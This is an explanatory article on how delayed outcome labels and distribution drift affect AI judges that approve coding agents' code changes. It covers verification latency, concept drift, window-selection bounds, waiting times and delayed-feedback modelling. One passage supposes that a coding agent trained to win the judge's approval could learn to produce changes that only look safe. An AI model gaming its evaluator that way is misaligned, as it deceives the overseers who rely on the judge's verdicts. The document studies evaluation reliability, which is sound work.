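# Drift between an AI judge's verdict and the arrival of the outcome

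## What changes between a judge's verdict and the outcome?

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or approves the output of another AI system. It gives its verdict at once, but evidence of whether the verdict was right often arrives much later. For example, a borrower may default in the third year of a loan, a forecast can't be checked until its date, and a program may fail weeks after release. In the meantime, the world and both AI systems can change, so evidence about the old decision may be less relevant to the next one.

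Software teams meet this problem in code review. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase, and if a reviewer approves it, the change "lands", or becomes part of the product. AI coding agents now write and submit some changes on their own, and language models have begun to do some of the reviewing. In Meta's RADAR system, a language model checks each change against categories of safe and risky signals. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), the model makes one yes-or-no decision about whether the change is safe enough to land without human review, and it approves only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 for everything in the change.

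Suppose a judge of this kind reviews a coding agent's changes. The agent is the judged system, and each approval or rejection is a verdict. Most approved changes do no harm, but some turn out to be defective. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day and a small fraction cause severe incidents. Investigators can trace some of these incidents to a single landed change, and that finding becomes the change's outcome label.

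### The timeline of one case

The judge scores a case x at time t, and the outcome label y arrives after a delay D, at time t + D. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines this delay as the time the label became available minus the time the case did, and sets it to infinity if the label never arrives. Infinite delays are common in code review, because a rejected change is never merged and nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

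*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites earlier work by Cabral and colleagues in which developers took from one day to more than eleven years to discover a defect, with medians typically close to 90 days or lower. A clean change has no defect to discover, so the team usually waits for a fixed time and then records the change as clean, according to *IRJIT* (2022). This risks an immature label, one assigned before a defect has had time to appear.

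For example, a judge approves a change on 3 March that renames a column in a database. The team watches for 90 days, sees no failure, and records "no defect" on 1 June. In the meantime, the company has switched to a newer model for the judge and a newer version of the coding agent, and another team has built a reporting service that reads the same database. So the June label applies to the old judge's verdict on the old agent's work, in the codebase as it was in March.

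Researchers studied this problem before language-model judges existed, in work on data streams, where cases arrive continuously and a model has to keep up with them. The standard examples are credit scoring and card fraud. Marrs, Hickey and Black named the interval between classification and verified outcome "verification latency" in a 2010 conference paper, *The Impact of Latency on Online Classification Learning with Concept Drift*. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, credit them with the term and list two earlier names: "time lag", from a 2004 chapter on updating credit scorecards, and "label delay", from 2008.

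Whether a label is delayed depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Marrs and colleagues compare two medical systems. One imitates an expert, so its label is available as soon as the expert decides, even if the expert is wrong. The other predicts which disease the patient really has, so it must wait for the correct diagnosis. Similarly, a code judge trained to agree with human reviewers can get its labels the same day, while one trained to predict defects must wait to see whether they appear.

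In *Modeling the Example Life-Cycle in an Online Classification Learner*, a companion paper, Marrs, Hickey and Black list what to store with each case: the description, the prediction, the true class, and the times when the model classified the case, when someone verified it, and when it went back into the training data. Systems of that period mostly kept only the last of these times. Marrs and colleagues argue that the time of classification is the one that matters, since delays vary and labels come back out of order. A batch of labels that arrives in June may include cases classified in February and in May. For a code judge, the record also needs the versions of the judge and the coding agent, and the state of the codebase.

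### Covariate shift and concept drift

Two distributions describe the judge's cases and their outcomes. P(x) is the mix of cases that reach the judge, including how many changes touch documentation, how many touch the database, and how long they are. P(y given x) is the probability of each outcome for a given kind of case, here the probability that a change with features x proves defective.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y given x) stays the same. This happens if the company starts giving the agent many more database changes, so the judge sees more of them, but they fail at the same rate as before. Concept drift is a change in P(y given x). The new reporting service causes concept drift because a column rename that broke nothing in March breaks the reports in June.

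Papers use the terms for drift differently. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, call any unforeseeable change in the joint distribution of x and y concept drift, which includes covariate shift. *An Evolving Population Approach to Data-Stream Classification with Extreme Verification Latency* (2023) uses "virtual" drift for a change in P(x) alone and "real" drift for a change in P(y given x). Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, add prior shift, a change in the overall share of each outcome. They point out that prior shift alone can change a model's measured accuracy and set off a drift alarm, even if the relation between cases and outcomes hasn't changed. A rising count of defects is therefore weak evidence of concept drift, since the agent may just be getting harder work.

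How much drift real codebases have depends on the codebase. *Deep Incremental Learning of Imbalanced Data for Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction* (2023) cut the histories of several projects into three-month segments and estimated, for each segment, how probable a defective change was immediately after another defective one. The figure swung back and forth in some projects and stayed nearly flat in others, Mozilla among them. (This is a measure of how defects cluster, so it can't separate the two kinds of change.)

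Drift can also differ between kinds of case within the same projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) divided each project's period of agent use into four quarters. Maintainers accepted about 76 to 82 percent of agent-written type-checking changes in every quarter, but their acceptance of test changes fell sharply. Acceptance shows what maintainers decided, not whether the code had defects, and the fall may reflect stricter reviewers or harder tasks. Still, someone who used acceptance as the outcome would find old labels reliable for type-checking changes but much less so for test changes.

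### The world, the coding agent and the judge

New business needs can shift the distribution of tasks the agent gets, and new services, dependencies or users can shift the distribution of outcomes from a given change once it lands.

A new coding agent changes P(x) because it writes different code. Whether it also changes P(y given x) depends on how much x contains. If x included the full text of the change and everything about the system it will run in, authorship would make no difference, since the same code behaves the same way whoever wrote it. But a judge sees only the change, a description and some of the surrounding code. Two agents can produce work that looks alike to the judge even though one tested it far more thoroughly, so a new agent can also change P(y given x), which is concept drift.

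Field evidence suggests that defect rates depend on who wrote the code, though it is hard to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged changes in public repositories for 90 days. Maintainers reverted 6.1 percent of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5 percent of those by Cognition's Devin, and 11.5 percent of those by human programmers. If reverts are the measure, a judge that had learned from Codex's record and then reviewed Devin's work would have started from a defect rate less than half the true one. But people choose which agent gets which task, so the gap reflects differences in the tasks as well as in the agents, as Kraishan acknowledges. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with as many human ones and found mostly non-significant differences in how often they introduced bugs.

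A product can also change while keeping its name. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), an analysis of how long merged lines of code last before someone modifies them, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code over the whole period, but longer among changes merged after mid-May 2025. A better agent or easier assignments could explain this.

Replacing the judge alters the verdicts, and therefore which changes land and ever receive a label. It moves neither distribution, because on the day of the replacement the same changes arrive and each would do the same harm if it landed. Prati and de Faria show that when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels, an accuracy estimate from the labelled cases can be biased as well as out of date, and waiting longer doesn't remove the bias. The estimate is merely out of date if neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends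 on the model or the outcome.

A judge can shift the distributions indirectly if those it evaluates adapt to it. Marrs and colleagues give the example of spammers, who alter their messages as soon as a filter improves. A coding agent trained to win a judge's approval could adapt in a similar way. Its code changes would come to look more like the ones the judge approves, which shifts P(x). If some of them only look safe, P(y given x) shifts as well.

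### Stale labels are true

The label "no defect" on the column renamed in March is correct and will stay correct, but it is stale because the conditions behind it ended when the reporting service went live. If the rename had corrupted some records and nobody had noticed, the label would be false and would need to be corrected. Since it is only stale, it needs a date instead, so that nobody takes it for a fact about June.

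Marrs and colleagues argue for this reading with the example of card fraud. A verified fraud gives the learner evidence about the rule in force when the purchase took place, and they treat the time until verification as "purely administrative". Code fits that description less well. A fraudulent purchase was fraudulent from the start, whereas a code change can be sound on the day it lands and fail six weeks later because someone edited a function it relies on. Part of the outcome is therefore determined during the delay. The sensible response is to give the judge's question a time limit, such as "will this change cause a failure within 90 days?". A failure caused by someone else's later edit then counts against the verdict, which may be unfair to the judge but makes the label's meaning clear.

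Kraishan's revert rates, for example, appeared in September 2026 but describe changes from December 2024 to July 2025. Nothing has made them false, but Kraishan warns that the conclusions may not apply to later versions of the agents.

### Three uses of an outcome

A team can use a late label to grade the old verdict, to estimate how accurate the current judge is on current cases, or to train the current judge.

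The difference between grading and estimating is easy to see in symbols. Write J for the judge and J(x) for the outcome its verdict implies. Its accuracy at time t is

A(t) = Σ P_t(x) · P_t(y = J_t(x) given x), summed over all kinds of case x.

Labels that arrive at time t + D for cases judged at time t are evidence about A(t), but the team usually wants to know A(t + D). By then, the mix of cases, the behaviour of each kind of case and the judge may all have changed.

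In a hypothetical example, the same judge reviews two kinds of change, routine edits and database changes, over two months. It approves everything in both months, so rejected cases don't affect the example.

| | Database changes, share of all cases | Defect rate, routine edits | Defect rate, database changes | Approved changes that prove defective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 10% | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
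| June, after covariate shift | 40% | 2% | 20% | 9.2% |
| June, after concept drift | 10% | 2% | 50% | 6.8% |

The grade for March is 3.8 percent wrong approvals, and neither version of June alters it. Drift leaves this use of an outcome intact.

The 3.8 percent estimate of the judge's present error rate is badly off in both versions. The team can correct it after covariate shift because the March defect rates for each kind of change still hold. Weighting them by the June mix gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. Reweighting by kind of change can't correct the estimate after concept drift, because the March labels put the defect rate for database changes at 20 percent and it is now 50 percent.

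Training is affected similarly. Under covariate shift, a judge can still learn the correct risk of database changes from the March labels, although only about 100 in every 1,000 cases are database changes, with some 20 defects among them. Under concept drift, the March labels understate that risk. If the company wants a human to look at anything with more than a 30 percent risk of failure, a judge trained on those labels will keep approving database changes even though half of them now fail.

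Delay without drift is a much milder problem. Krempl and Spiliopoulou liken it to a cold start, because the team waits once for the first labels, and after that delayed labels are as good as fresh ones. When drift and delay occur together, all the labelled cases come from obsolete distributions, and none of the recent cases have labels yet. The team can still estimate the present P(x) from the recent cases, so it can see covariate shift as it happens by noticing that more database changes are coming in. Concept drift is visible in unlabelled cases only if P(x) changes too. The reporting service doesn't change P(x), so the June database changes look just like the March ones, and the team learns of the difference when the reports break.

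## How much accuracy does a late label cost?

If a team waits 90 days for its labels, its newest labeled examples are always 90 days old, and how much accuracy it loses depends on how fast conditions change in that time. Learning theory has a standard error bound for drift when labels arrive immediately. Delay adds one term to that bound, which can easily become the largest.

### How far back to look

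If labels arrive without delay, the team has an outcome label for every change up to yesterday. It wants to pick a judge for today. The candidates could be twenty prompts for the same language model, or all the settings of a small classifier. The team tests each candidate on the labels from the latest r days and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

If r is small, there are few labels, and a candidate may score best by luck. This statistical error shrinks as r grows. If r is large, many of the labels are stale, and the test may favour a judge that would have done well some time ago. This drift error grows with r.

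Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, state the trade-off as a bound. They define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in error rate that any candidate shows between them. Write P_T for the distribution of cases and outcomes today, P_{T−t} for the one t steps ago, and S_r for the sample of the latest r labelled cases, with one case per step. Leaving out a term for the level of confidence, the bound is

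distance(P_T, S_r) ≤ C/√r + the largest distance(P_T, P_{T−t}) for t < r.

The constant C grows with the variety of the candidates. For yes-or-no judges, C is proportional to √ν, where ν is the VC dimension of the candidates. This is the largest number of cases for which the candidates can produce every possible combination of verdicts.

If the distance is 0.05, each candidate's measured error rate is within 5 percentage points of its true rate today. The winner of the test is then at most 10 points worse than the best candidate, since the test can understate the winner's error rate by 5 points and overstate the best candidate's by 5. So the same bound applies whether the team wants to estimate the current judge's accuracy or train a new judge.

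Earlier work mostly assumed a known limit Δ on the drift per step. The drift error is then at most rΔ, the best window is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) cases, and the error at that window is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). Mazzetto and Upfal credit this result to a 1998 paper by Long, and under the same assumption no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, gives the same trade-off, with k in place of ν, for the simpler task of estimating how common each of k kinds of case is today. Without drift, the error would go to zero as cases accumulated, but with drift, including labels beyond a certain age increases the error.

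### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

In practice nobody knows Δ, and it is hard to estimate when each step supplies only one case. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't need Δ. Their theorem guarantees that, with a probability the user chooses, the error is within a constant factor of the bound at the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term.

The algorithm only checks whether a longer window would still help. It starts with the latest case and doubles the window to 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each size r, it compares every candidate's error rate on the latest r cases with its error rate on the latest 2r, and takes the largest difference. If that difference is more than four times the statistical error for r cases, it stops and keeps r. Otherwise, noise could explain the difference, and it moves on to 2r. With C = 1 and the logarithmic terms left out, the threshold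 at 1,600 cases is 4/√1600 = 0.1. The algorithm misses smaller drifts, but they do limited damage because they are not much larger than the noise in a window of that size.

For yes-or-no judges, a team can measure drift without comparing every candidate, even if there are infinitely many. It flips the labels of the newer half of the 2r cases, then trains one judge on all of them. Without drift, no judge can do well on this mixture, because any pattern that fits the older half is wrong for the flipped newer half. The better the trained judge does, the more the two halves differ. Mazzetto and Upfal acknowledge that finding the exact best judge is computationally hard for many kinds of model, and that an approximation weakens the guarantee. A team choosing among only twenty prompts can instead compare each prompt's error rates on the two halves.

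*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) applies the same stopping rule to weak supervision, which uses the outputs of several unreliable labelers in place of true labels. The original 2023 algorithm uses a worst-case figure for the statistical error. That figure is too high if most cases belong to a few common kinds, so the algorithm can choose the wrong window. The algorithm in Mazzetto's later paper estimates the error from the data instead.

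An earlier paper, *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015), covers pure concept drift, where a target rule labels each case without noise and changes over time. The size of each change is the share of cases on which the new rule disagrees with the old one. The paper's algorithm also adapts to an unknown drift rate, by looking for the longest recent stretch of cases on which some candidate rule makes only about ν mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

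When every step has size Δ, the error is about √(νΔ), again up to a logarithmic factor. If νΔ is 0.001, the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 under the cube-root rule. The error is smaller because noise-free labels let the statistical error fall as 1/r instead of 1/√r. Code review labels are noisy, since two changes that look the same to the judge can turn out differently, so Mazzetto and Upfal's bound fits better.

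### Adding the delay

Now suppose that every label arrives D days late. The formula below is a derivation from Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem, not a published result.

The team receives n labels a day, and no candidate's error rate changes by more than d from one day to the next. The newest label belongs to a case from D days ago. Treat that day as "today" and apply the theorem. The latest r days of labels contain nr cases, so they give the error rates as of that day to within C/√(nr) + dr. Since then, each error rate may have moved by up to d a day for D days. In the worst case the errors add up, so

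error ≤ C/√(nr) + d(r + D).

To find the best window, differentiate with respect to r and set the result to zero. The term dD is a constant and drops out, which leaves

r* = (C / (2d√n))^(2/3).

D doesn't appear in this formula, so a team with slow labels gains nothing by shortening its window to make up for the delay, or by lengthening it because it has little recent evidence. At the best window the bound equals 3dr* + dD. More labels reduce 3dr*, though only in inverse proportion to the cube root of their number, and they don't affect dD.

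For example, take C = 1 and d = 0.001, so that an error rate can move by a tenth of a percentage point a day, or 9 points in 90 days. (In the example with March and June, wrong approvals rose from 3.8 percent to 6.8 or 9.2 percent, so this is faster but not absurdly so.)

| | Labels a day | Delay | Drift a day | Best window | 3dr* | dD | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 14 days | 0.041 | 0 | 0.041 |
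| Starting point | 100 | 90 days | 0.001 | 14 days | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.131 |
| A hundred times more labels | 10,000 | 90 days | 0.001 | 3 days | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Half the delay | 100 | 45 days | 0.001 | 14 days | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.086 |
| Half the drift | 100 | 90 days | 0.0005 | 22 days | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.077 |

Halving the delay lowers the bound more than any increase in the number of labels. Even with unlimited labels, the bound would be 0.090.

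The delay reduces accuracy more than all other factors combined once D exceeds 3r*. Teams with more data reach this point at a shorter delay, about 9 days with 10,000 labels a day compared with about 41 days with 100.

I would trust the comparison between the rows more than any single entry, because the exact numbers depend on some choices. The bound treats every label in the window as if it had drifted as much as the oldest one. Using the average age instead roughly halves the dr term, which gives a best window of about 22 days and a bound of about 0.122, with dD unchanged. C = 1 is also only illustrative, and the constants in Mazzetto and Upfal's proof are large (one multiplier is 21).

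In the preprint *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) works out the effect of delay without drift, for labels that arrive at random times, or never if they miss a cutoff. For an idealised learner, the effective number of cases is proportional to nq, where n here is the total number of cases and q is the share of labels that arrive before the cutoff. If half the labels arrive in time, collecting twice as many cases makes up for the loss, but no number of cases makes up for dD.

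### Could a cleverer method remove the delay term?

An argument that Hanneke and colleagues use for a different purpose suggests that dD reflects a real loss of accuracy and isn't just the result of a loose upper bound. They consider points on a circle, divided into two classes by a straight line through the centre. At each step a coin toss decides how the line turns. The learner has to predict before it has the result of the toss, so its probability of error is proportional to the size of the step.

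The same argument works for a wait of D days. One coin toss decides whether the line turns clockwise or anticlockwise, by d a day, for the whole wait. The labels that have arrived are the same in both cases. The two possible lines disagree on a share 2dD of the points, and on each of those points any judge is wrong for one of the two lines. Averaged over the coin toss, the judge's error is therefore at least dD, or 0.09 in the example. This is again a derivation, and it requires dD to be at most one half. So no method can remove the term without information about the drift beyond its maximum speed.

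The adaptive window doesn't supply that knowledge. If the team runs Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm on late labels, it compares 90-day-old cases with slightly older ones, and a reporting service that went live last week affects neither group. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) split the drift into the difference between older labels and the latest ones, which can be estimated from data, and the difference between the latest labels and the case to predict, which can't be estimated without some assumption about how the distribution moves. Their bounds hold for predictions any number of steps ahead and are the closest published result to the formula above, but the paper doesn't work out how much accuracy is lost as the lead gets longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that drift is most likely to go undetected during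 the wait for labels.

*Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) combines delay and drift in another setting, online convex optimisation. In each round a learner picks a point, an opponent picks a penalty function, and the learner gets information about that function only later. The paper compares the learner's total penalty with that of a sequence of choices that is allowed to move. Its best algorithm keeps the difference to the order of √(DT(P + 1)), where D is the longest delay, T the number of rounds and P the total distance that the comparison sequence moves, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The average difference per round is roughly the square root of the product of the delay and the movement per round. The square root doesn't carry over to code review, because the opponent makes this setting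 harsher, but in both settings the loss depends on delay multiplied by drift.

### When drift isn't slow and steady

Under the formula, the loss of accuracy grows linearly with the delay. In experiments, *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that the loss always grew with delay, but gradually on some datasets and suddenly on others.

The formula fits sudden drift badly. Suppose that error rates jump by 0.18 every 180 days and stay constant in between. The limit on daily drift, D, then has to be at least 0.18. With a 90-day delay, that makes dD about 16, which is useless as a bound because no error rate exceeds 1. But the average drift is still 0.001 a day. After each jump, the team's estimate is wrong by 0.18 for 90 days, until new labels start to arrive. If the team drops the old labels at once and we ignore sampling noise, the estimate is then right for the next 90 days.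 The average error is 0.09, the same as before. So if D is the average daily drift, dD is a reasonable estimate of the long-run average error, but the error on any given day is either 0.18 or zero.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) measures delay relative to the length of the transition from the old conditions to the new ones. It tests delays of 0.25, 1 and 2 times this length in simulated streams. The same ratio appears in the formula's delay term. If error rates change by a total of J, spread evenly over W days, then d = J/W and the delay term is J × D/W. Once the delay is longer than the transition, the loss of accuracy stops growing at J because the change is complete. If the change was total, the old labels give no information about the present.

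Drift can also cancel out. Mazzetto and Upfal construct an example in which the distribution moves by Δ at every step but never gets further than Δ from where it is today, because the reversed labels alternate between two small groups of cases. A long delay then reduces accuracy no more than a short one. Random drift falls between this case and steady drift. If an error rate moves up or down at random by 0.001 a day, it typically ends up about √90 × 0.001, or just under 0.01, from where it was 90 days earlier, compared with 0.09 if it moves in the same direction every day.

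With cyclical drift, a longer delay can be better than a shorter one. Suppose defects become more common before each quarterly release and rarer after it. Labels 90 days old come from the same point in the previous cycle, while labels 45 days old come from the opposite point. A team that always uses its latest labels would do worse with the shorter delay. To avoid this, the team could instead choose old cases whose conditions most resemble today's. Kuznetsov and Mohri give an example with a process that moves around a ring of states, where the odds of each move depend on the current state. Weighting all past cases equally generally gives a biased estimate of the next move, but using only the times when the process was in its present state removes the bias.

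Some drift doesn't change the right decision. If the risk of database changes rises from 5 to 15 percent, it stays below the company's 30 percent threshold for human review, so the judge should still approve them. A judge trained on the old labels will do so, although an estimate of its error rate from those labels is now too low. Covariate shift alone also doesn't change the best decision rule, as Awad and Sengar point out. Whether drift does harm also depends on which judges the team is choosing between. *Foundations of Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling for Time Series* (2018) notes that a measure of drift like Mazzetto and Upfal's can be zero even when the data change, if the set of candidate models is small enough. The d in the formula therefore depends on the candidate judges as well as the codebase, and a team that only wants to choose between two judges can often tolerate more drift than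 one that wants to report an accuracy figure.

The assumption that cases are independent has the opposite effect. In some projects defective changes cluster, so 100 labels a day may carry only as much information as far fewer independent ones, and the statistical error is larger than C/√(nr). This makes the best window longer but again does not change dD.

The most useful exception is a predictable trend, because the coin-toss argument works only if the learner can't guess the direction of the drift. If error rates have moved steadily in one direction for months, the team can fit a line to them and extend it to today. Mazzetto and Upfal mention 1997 work by Freund and Mansour in which a specialised algorithm improves on the general bound when drift has a constant direction.

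For a rough estimate of the gain from extrapolation, suppose an error rate changes exactly linearly and the team fits a linear regression to 180 days of labels, the newest of them 90 days old. The standard error of the projection to today is √13, or about 3.6, times that of a plain average over the same labels. At 100 labels a day, with C/√(nr) as the standard error of the average, the projection's standard error is about 0.027, compared with an error of 0.131 for the best window without extrapolation. All of the remaining error is statistical, so more labels would reduce it further. But if the trend reverses on the day of the newest label, so that the error rate falls by 0.09 when the line predicts a rise of 0.09, the projection is wrong by 0.18, twice the error from assuming no change.

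## How long should one wait before treating silence as a good outcome?

In the formula for delay, every label arrives D days late. In code review, a change is labeled "defective" when someone traces a failure to it, but it is labeled "clean" only when the team stops waiting for a failure. The team therefore has to choose a waiting time W for approved changes.

In *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Song and Minku label a change "defective" as soon as someone finds a defect in it. If the change already had a clean label, the new label replaces that immature one. A short wait therefore produces false clean labels. Waiting longer makes the labels more often true, but they may be stale.

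### A worked example

Suppose that 10 percent of changes are defective and that discovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so a defect that is still hidden has the same chance of being found each day. The share of defects found by day W is then 1 − exp(−W/60).

Suppose also that each day of waiting costs 0.001 in drift, the rate used earlier. Adding the two costs gives

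cost(W) = 0.1 exp(−W/60) + 0.001W.

| Wait | Defects found | False clean labels, share of all changes | Drift cost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 days | 0% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 30 days | 39% | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| 90 days | 78% | 0.022 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
| 180 days | 95% | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.185 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(−W/60) = 0.6, so the best wait is about 31 days.

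That number is an illustration, not a recommendation. At 31 days, 60 percent of the defective changes still carry a clean label, and the sum is barely lower than with no wait. The sum also gives a false clean label the same weight as an equal amount of drift. If a false clean label does five times as much harm, the best wait is 127 days. Drift mainly affects the clean labels, because the team can use a defective label as soon as it has one.

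Slower discovery doesn't always call for a longer wait. If the mean discovery time is 100 days or more, even the first day of waiting uncovers too few defects to outweigh the drift it adds, so the formula gives a wait of zero. In that case no waiting time works well, and the team has to correct for the missing defects another way.

### Obvious failures surface first

The defects a team knows about on day 30 overrepresent the kinds that are quick to find. Suppose half of all defects cause crashes and take 10 days to find on average, while the other half silently corrupt data and take 110 days. The overall mean is still 60 days. By day 30 the team has found 95 percent of the crashes but only 24 percent of the corruptions, so crashes make up 80 percent of the known defects. A judge trained on these labels would learn that changes that corrupt data are mostly fine.

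Leaving the silent changes out of the training data doesn't help. Before day W, the only changes with labels are defective ones.

Comparisons between coding agents can have the same problem. Kraishan's revert rates cover the first 90 days after a merge, so an agent whose mistakes take longer to surface would look safer than it is. The rates alone can't show whether the agents differ in how long their mistakes take to surface.

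### How long defects stay hidden in practice

*Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the delays of one day to more than eleven years mentioned earlier. "Just-in-time" means that a model predicts whether a change is defective as soon as a programmer submits it, as a code judge does. The delays varied greatly both between and within the ten open-source projects, five of which are in this table.

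| Project | Days to find a quarter of the known defects | Half | Three quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 140 |
| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 |
| Spring-Integration | 75 | 417 | 1,030 |

An exponential distribution fits these figures badly. Under that distribution, finding three quarters of the defects takes twice as long as finding half. In the ten projects, it took between about 2.5 and 9 times as long. Many defects were found within days, while others took years to find.

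Silence is therefore weaker evidence than the worked example suggests. About 20 percent of Camel's changes were defective. On day 29, half of those defects were still hidden, so about 11 percent of the silent changes were defective. On day 266, the figure was still about 6 percent. These calculations leave out defects that nobody has found yet, so the real delays are longer.

Cabral and colleagues consider waiting 90 days a good compromise. By then, most of the projects had found about half of their known defects or more, and McIntosh and Kamei had earlier recommended training only on changes from the past 90 days, because older ones can mislead a model. Song and Minku point out that the two recommendations conflict. A change is already 90 days old when it is labelled clean, so a team that followed both would have hardly any clean examples to train on.

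Slow discovery can also make defects look much rarer than they are. For part of Spring-Integration's history, the running average of defective labels was below 0.001 percent. A model trained on such a stream may learn to approve everything. Cabral and colleagues' method monitors how many recent changes the model flags as defective and, if there are too few, repeats the known defects more often in training. Compared with the best existing methods, it narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy on defective and on clean changes by up to 64 percent. A successor, *Towards reliable online just-in-time software defect prediction* (2022), reports more stable performance on all its datasets, which also came from ten projects. But repeating known defects can't teach a model about kinds of defect that nobody has found yet.

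### Does a longer wait give a better estimate?

Song and Minku tested waits of 15, 30, 60 and 90 days on 13 projects. They dropped the most recent part of each project's history to get nearly true labels, since each remaining change had then had enough time for 99 percent of known defects to surface. They then compared a model's true performance with the estimate a team would have made at the time.

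Waiting 90 days instead of 15 lowered the share of defective changes falsely labeled clean by a median of 26 percent, with reductions of about 10 percent in JGroups and 71 percent in wp-Calypso. But the longer wait usually made estimates of current performance less accurate. The median loss of accuracy was 3.7 percent, and it reached about 25 percent in VSCode. In four projects, the longer wait improved the estimates. False labels alone changed the accuracy of the estimates by at most about 3 percent, so Song and Minku attribute most of the loss of accuracy to drift, though they couldn't measure drift directly.

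This is evidence for short waits, but it depends on the measure of performance. The measure here was the G-mean, the square root of the product of the share of defective changes the model catches and the share of clean changes it passes. Hidden defects are usually a small part of the changes labelled clean, so they barely affect the second share, and the first share is calculated only from defects that someone has found. Hidden defects matter more to a team that counts failures among approved changes, because each one is a failure missing from the count. In the worked example, a judge that approves everything is wrong 10 percent of the time, but on day 30 it appears to be wrong only 3.9 percent of the time.

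Waiting time rarely changed which model performed best, so a short wait, like drift, is less of a problem for choosing between two judges than for reporting an error rate. *On the validity of retrospective predictive performance evaluation* (2023) also concludes that published performance figures are probably reliable across different waits.

### Modelling the discovery time

Online advertisers want to know whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy something, but the purchase may follow weeks later. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) describes the same trade-off between accurate labels and a fresh model. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) avoids a fixed wait by fitting two models together, one for whether a purchase will ever happen and one for how long it takes.

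For code, let p(x) be the probability that a change with features x is defective, and let λ(x) be the daily rate at which such a defect comes to light. The equations, as given by Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, cover two kinds of record:

- For a defect found after d days, the probability density is p(x) · λ(x) · exp(−λ(x)d).
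- For a change that is still silent after e days, the probability is 1 − p(x) + p(x) · exp(−λ(x)e).

The second expression adds the probability that the change is sound to the probability that it is defective and nobody has noticed. Training fits p and λ to make the full set of records as probable as possible. Afterwards the team keeps p and discards λ, because it needed the discovery time only to interpret the silence.

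In the worked example, the probability of silence on day 30 is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.961. Hidden defects account for 0.061 of this, so a change that is still silent has a 6.3 percent chance of being defective. By day 180 the chance falls to 0.6 percent. Silence therefore goes from being almost no evidence after one day to being almost as good as a clean label after a long wait.

The method can use changes from last week, which reduces staleness, but young cases carry little information, so the estimate is noisier. Suppose the team knows the discovery rate and has 1,000 changes that are all 30 days old. It expects to have found 39 defects. Dividing by the 39 percent of defects that should have surfaced by then removes the bias and gives an estimated defect rate of 10 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the changes are one day old, the team expects to have found fewer than two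 defects, and the standard error is 7.8 points.

It also needs the right shape for the discovery curve. An exponential curve with Camel's median would predict that 99.8 percent of defects had been discovered by day 266, when the true figure was 75 percent. The model would then treat silent changes as almost certainly sound. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports similar difficulties in advertising, where delays have a long tail, differ between advertisers and often fit no standard family of curves. Ktena and colleagues cite a later version of Chapelle's model that estimates the curve without assuming a shape, but they expect any separate delay model to make a production system more complex and expensive.

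### Training at once and correcting later

Ktena and colleagues worked on video advertisements at Twitter, where clicks could arrive anywhere from a minute to a day after the advertisement appeared. In their experience, delaying a model's updates by even five minutes could badly hurt its performance, so they set the waiting time to zero. Each case enters the training data immediately as a negative, and if a click arrives, the same case enters again as a positive.

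This makes positives look too rare, but by a known amount. Take 100 code changes, 10 of them defective. The training data eventually contain 100 negatives and 10 positives, so a model that fits them perfectly predicts a defect rate of b = 10/110, or 9.1 percent. The formula

p = b / (1 − b)

turns this back into 10 percent. A second version builds the correction into training. It multiplies the weight of each positive by 1 + p and that of each negative by (1 − p)(1 + p), with the model's current estimate in place of the unknown p.

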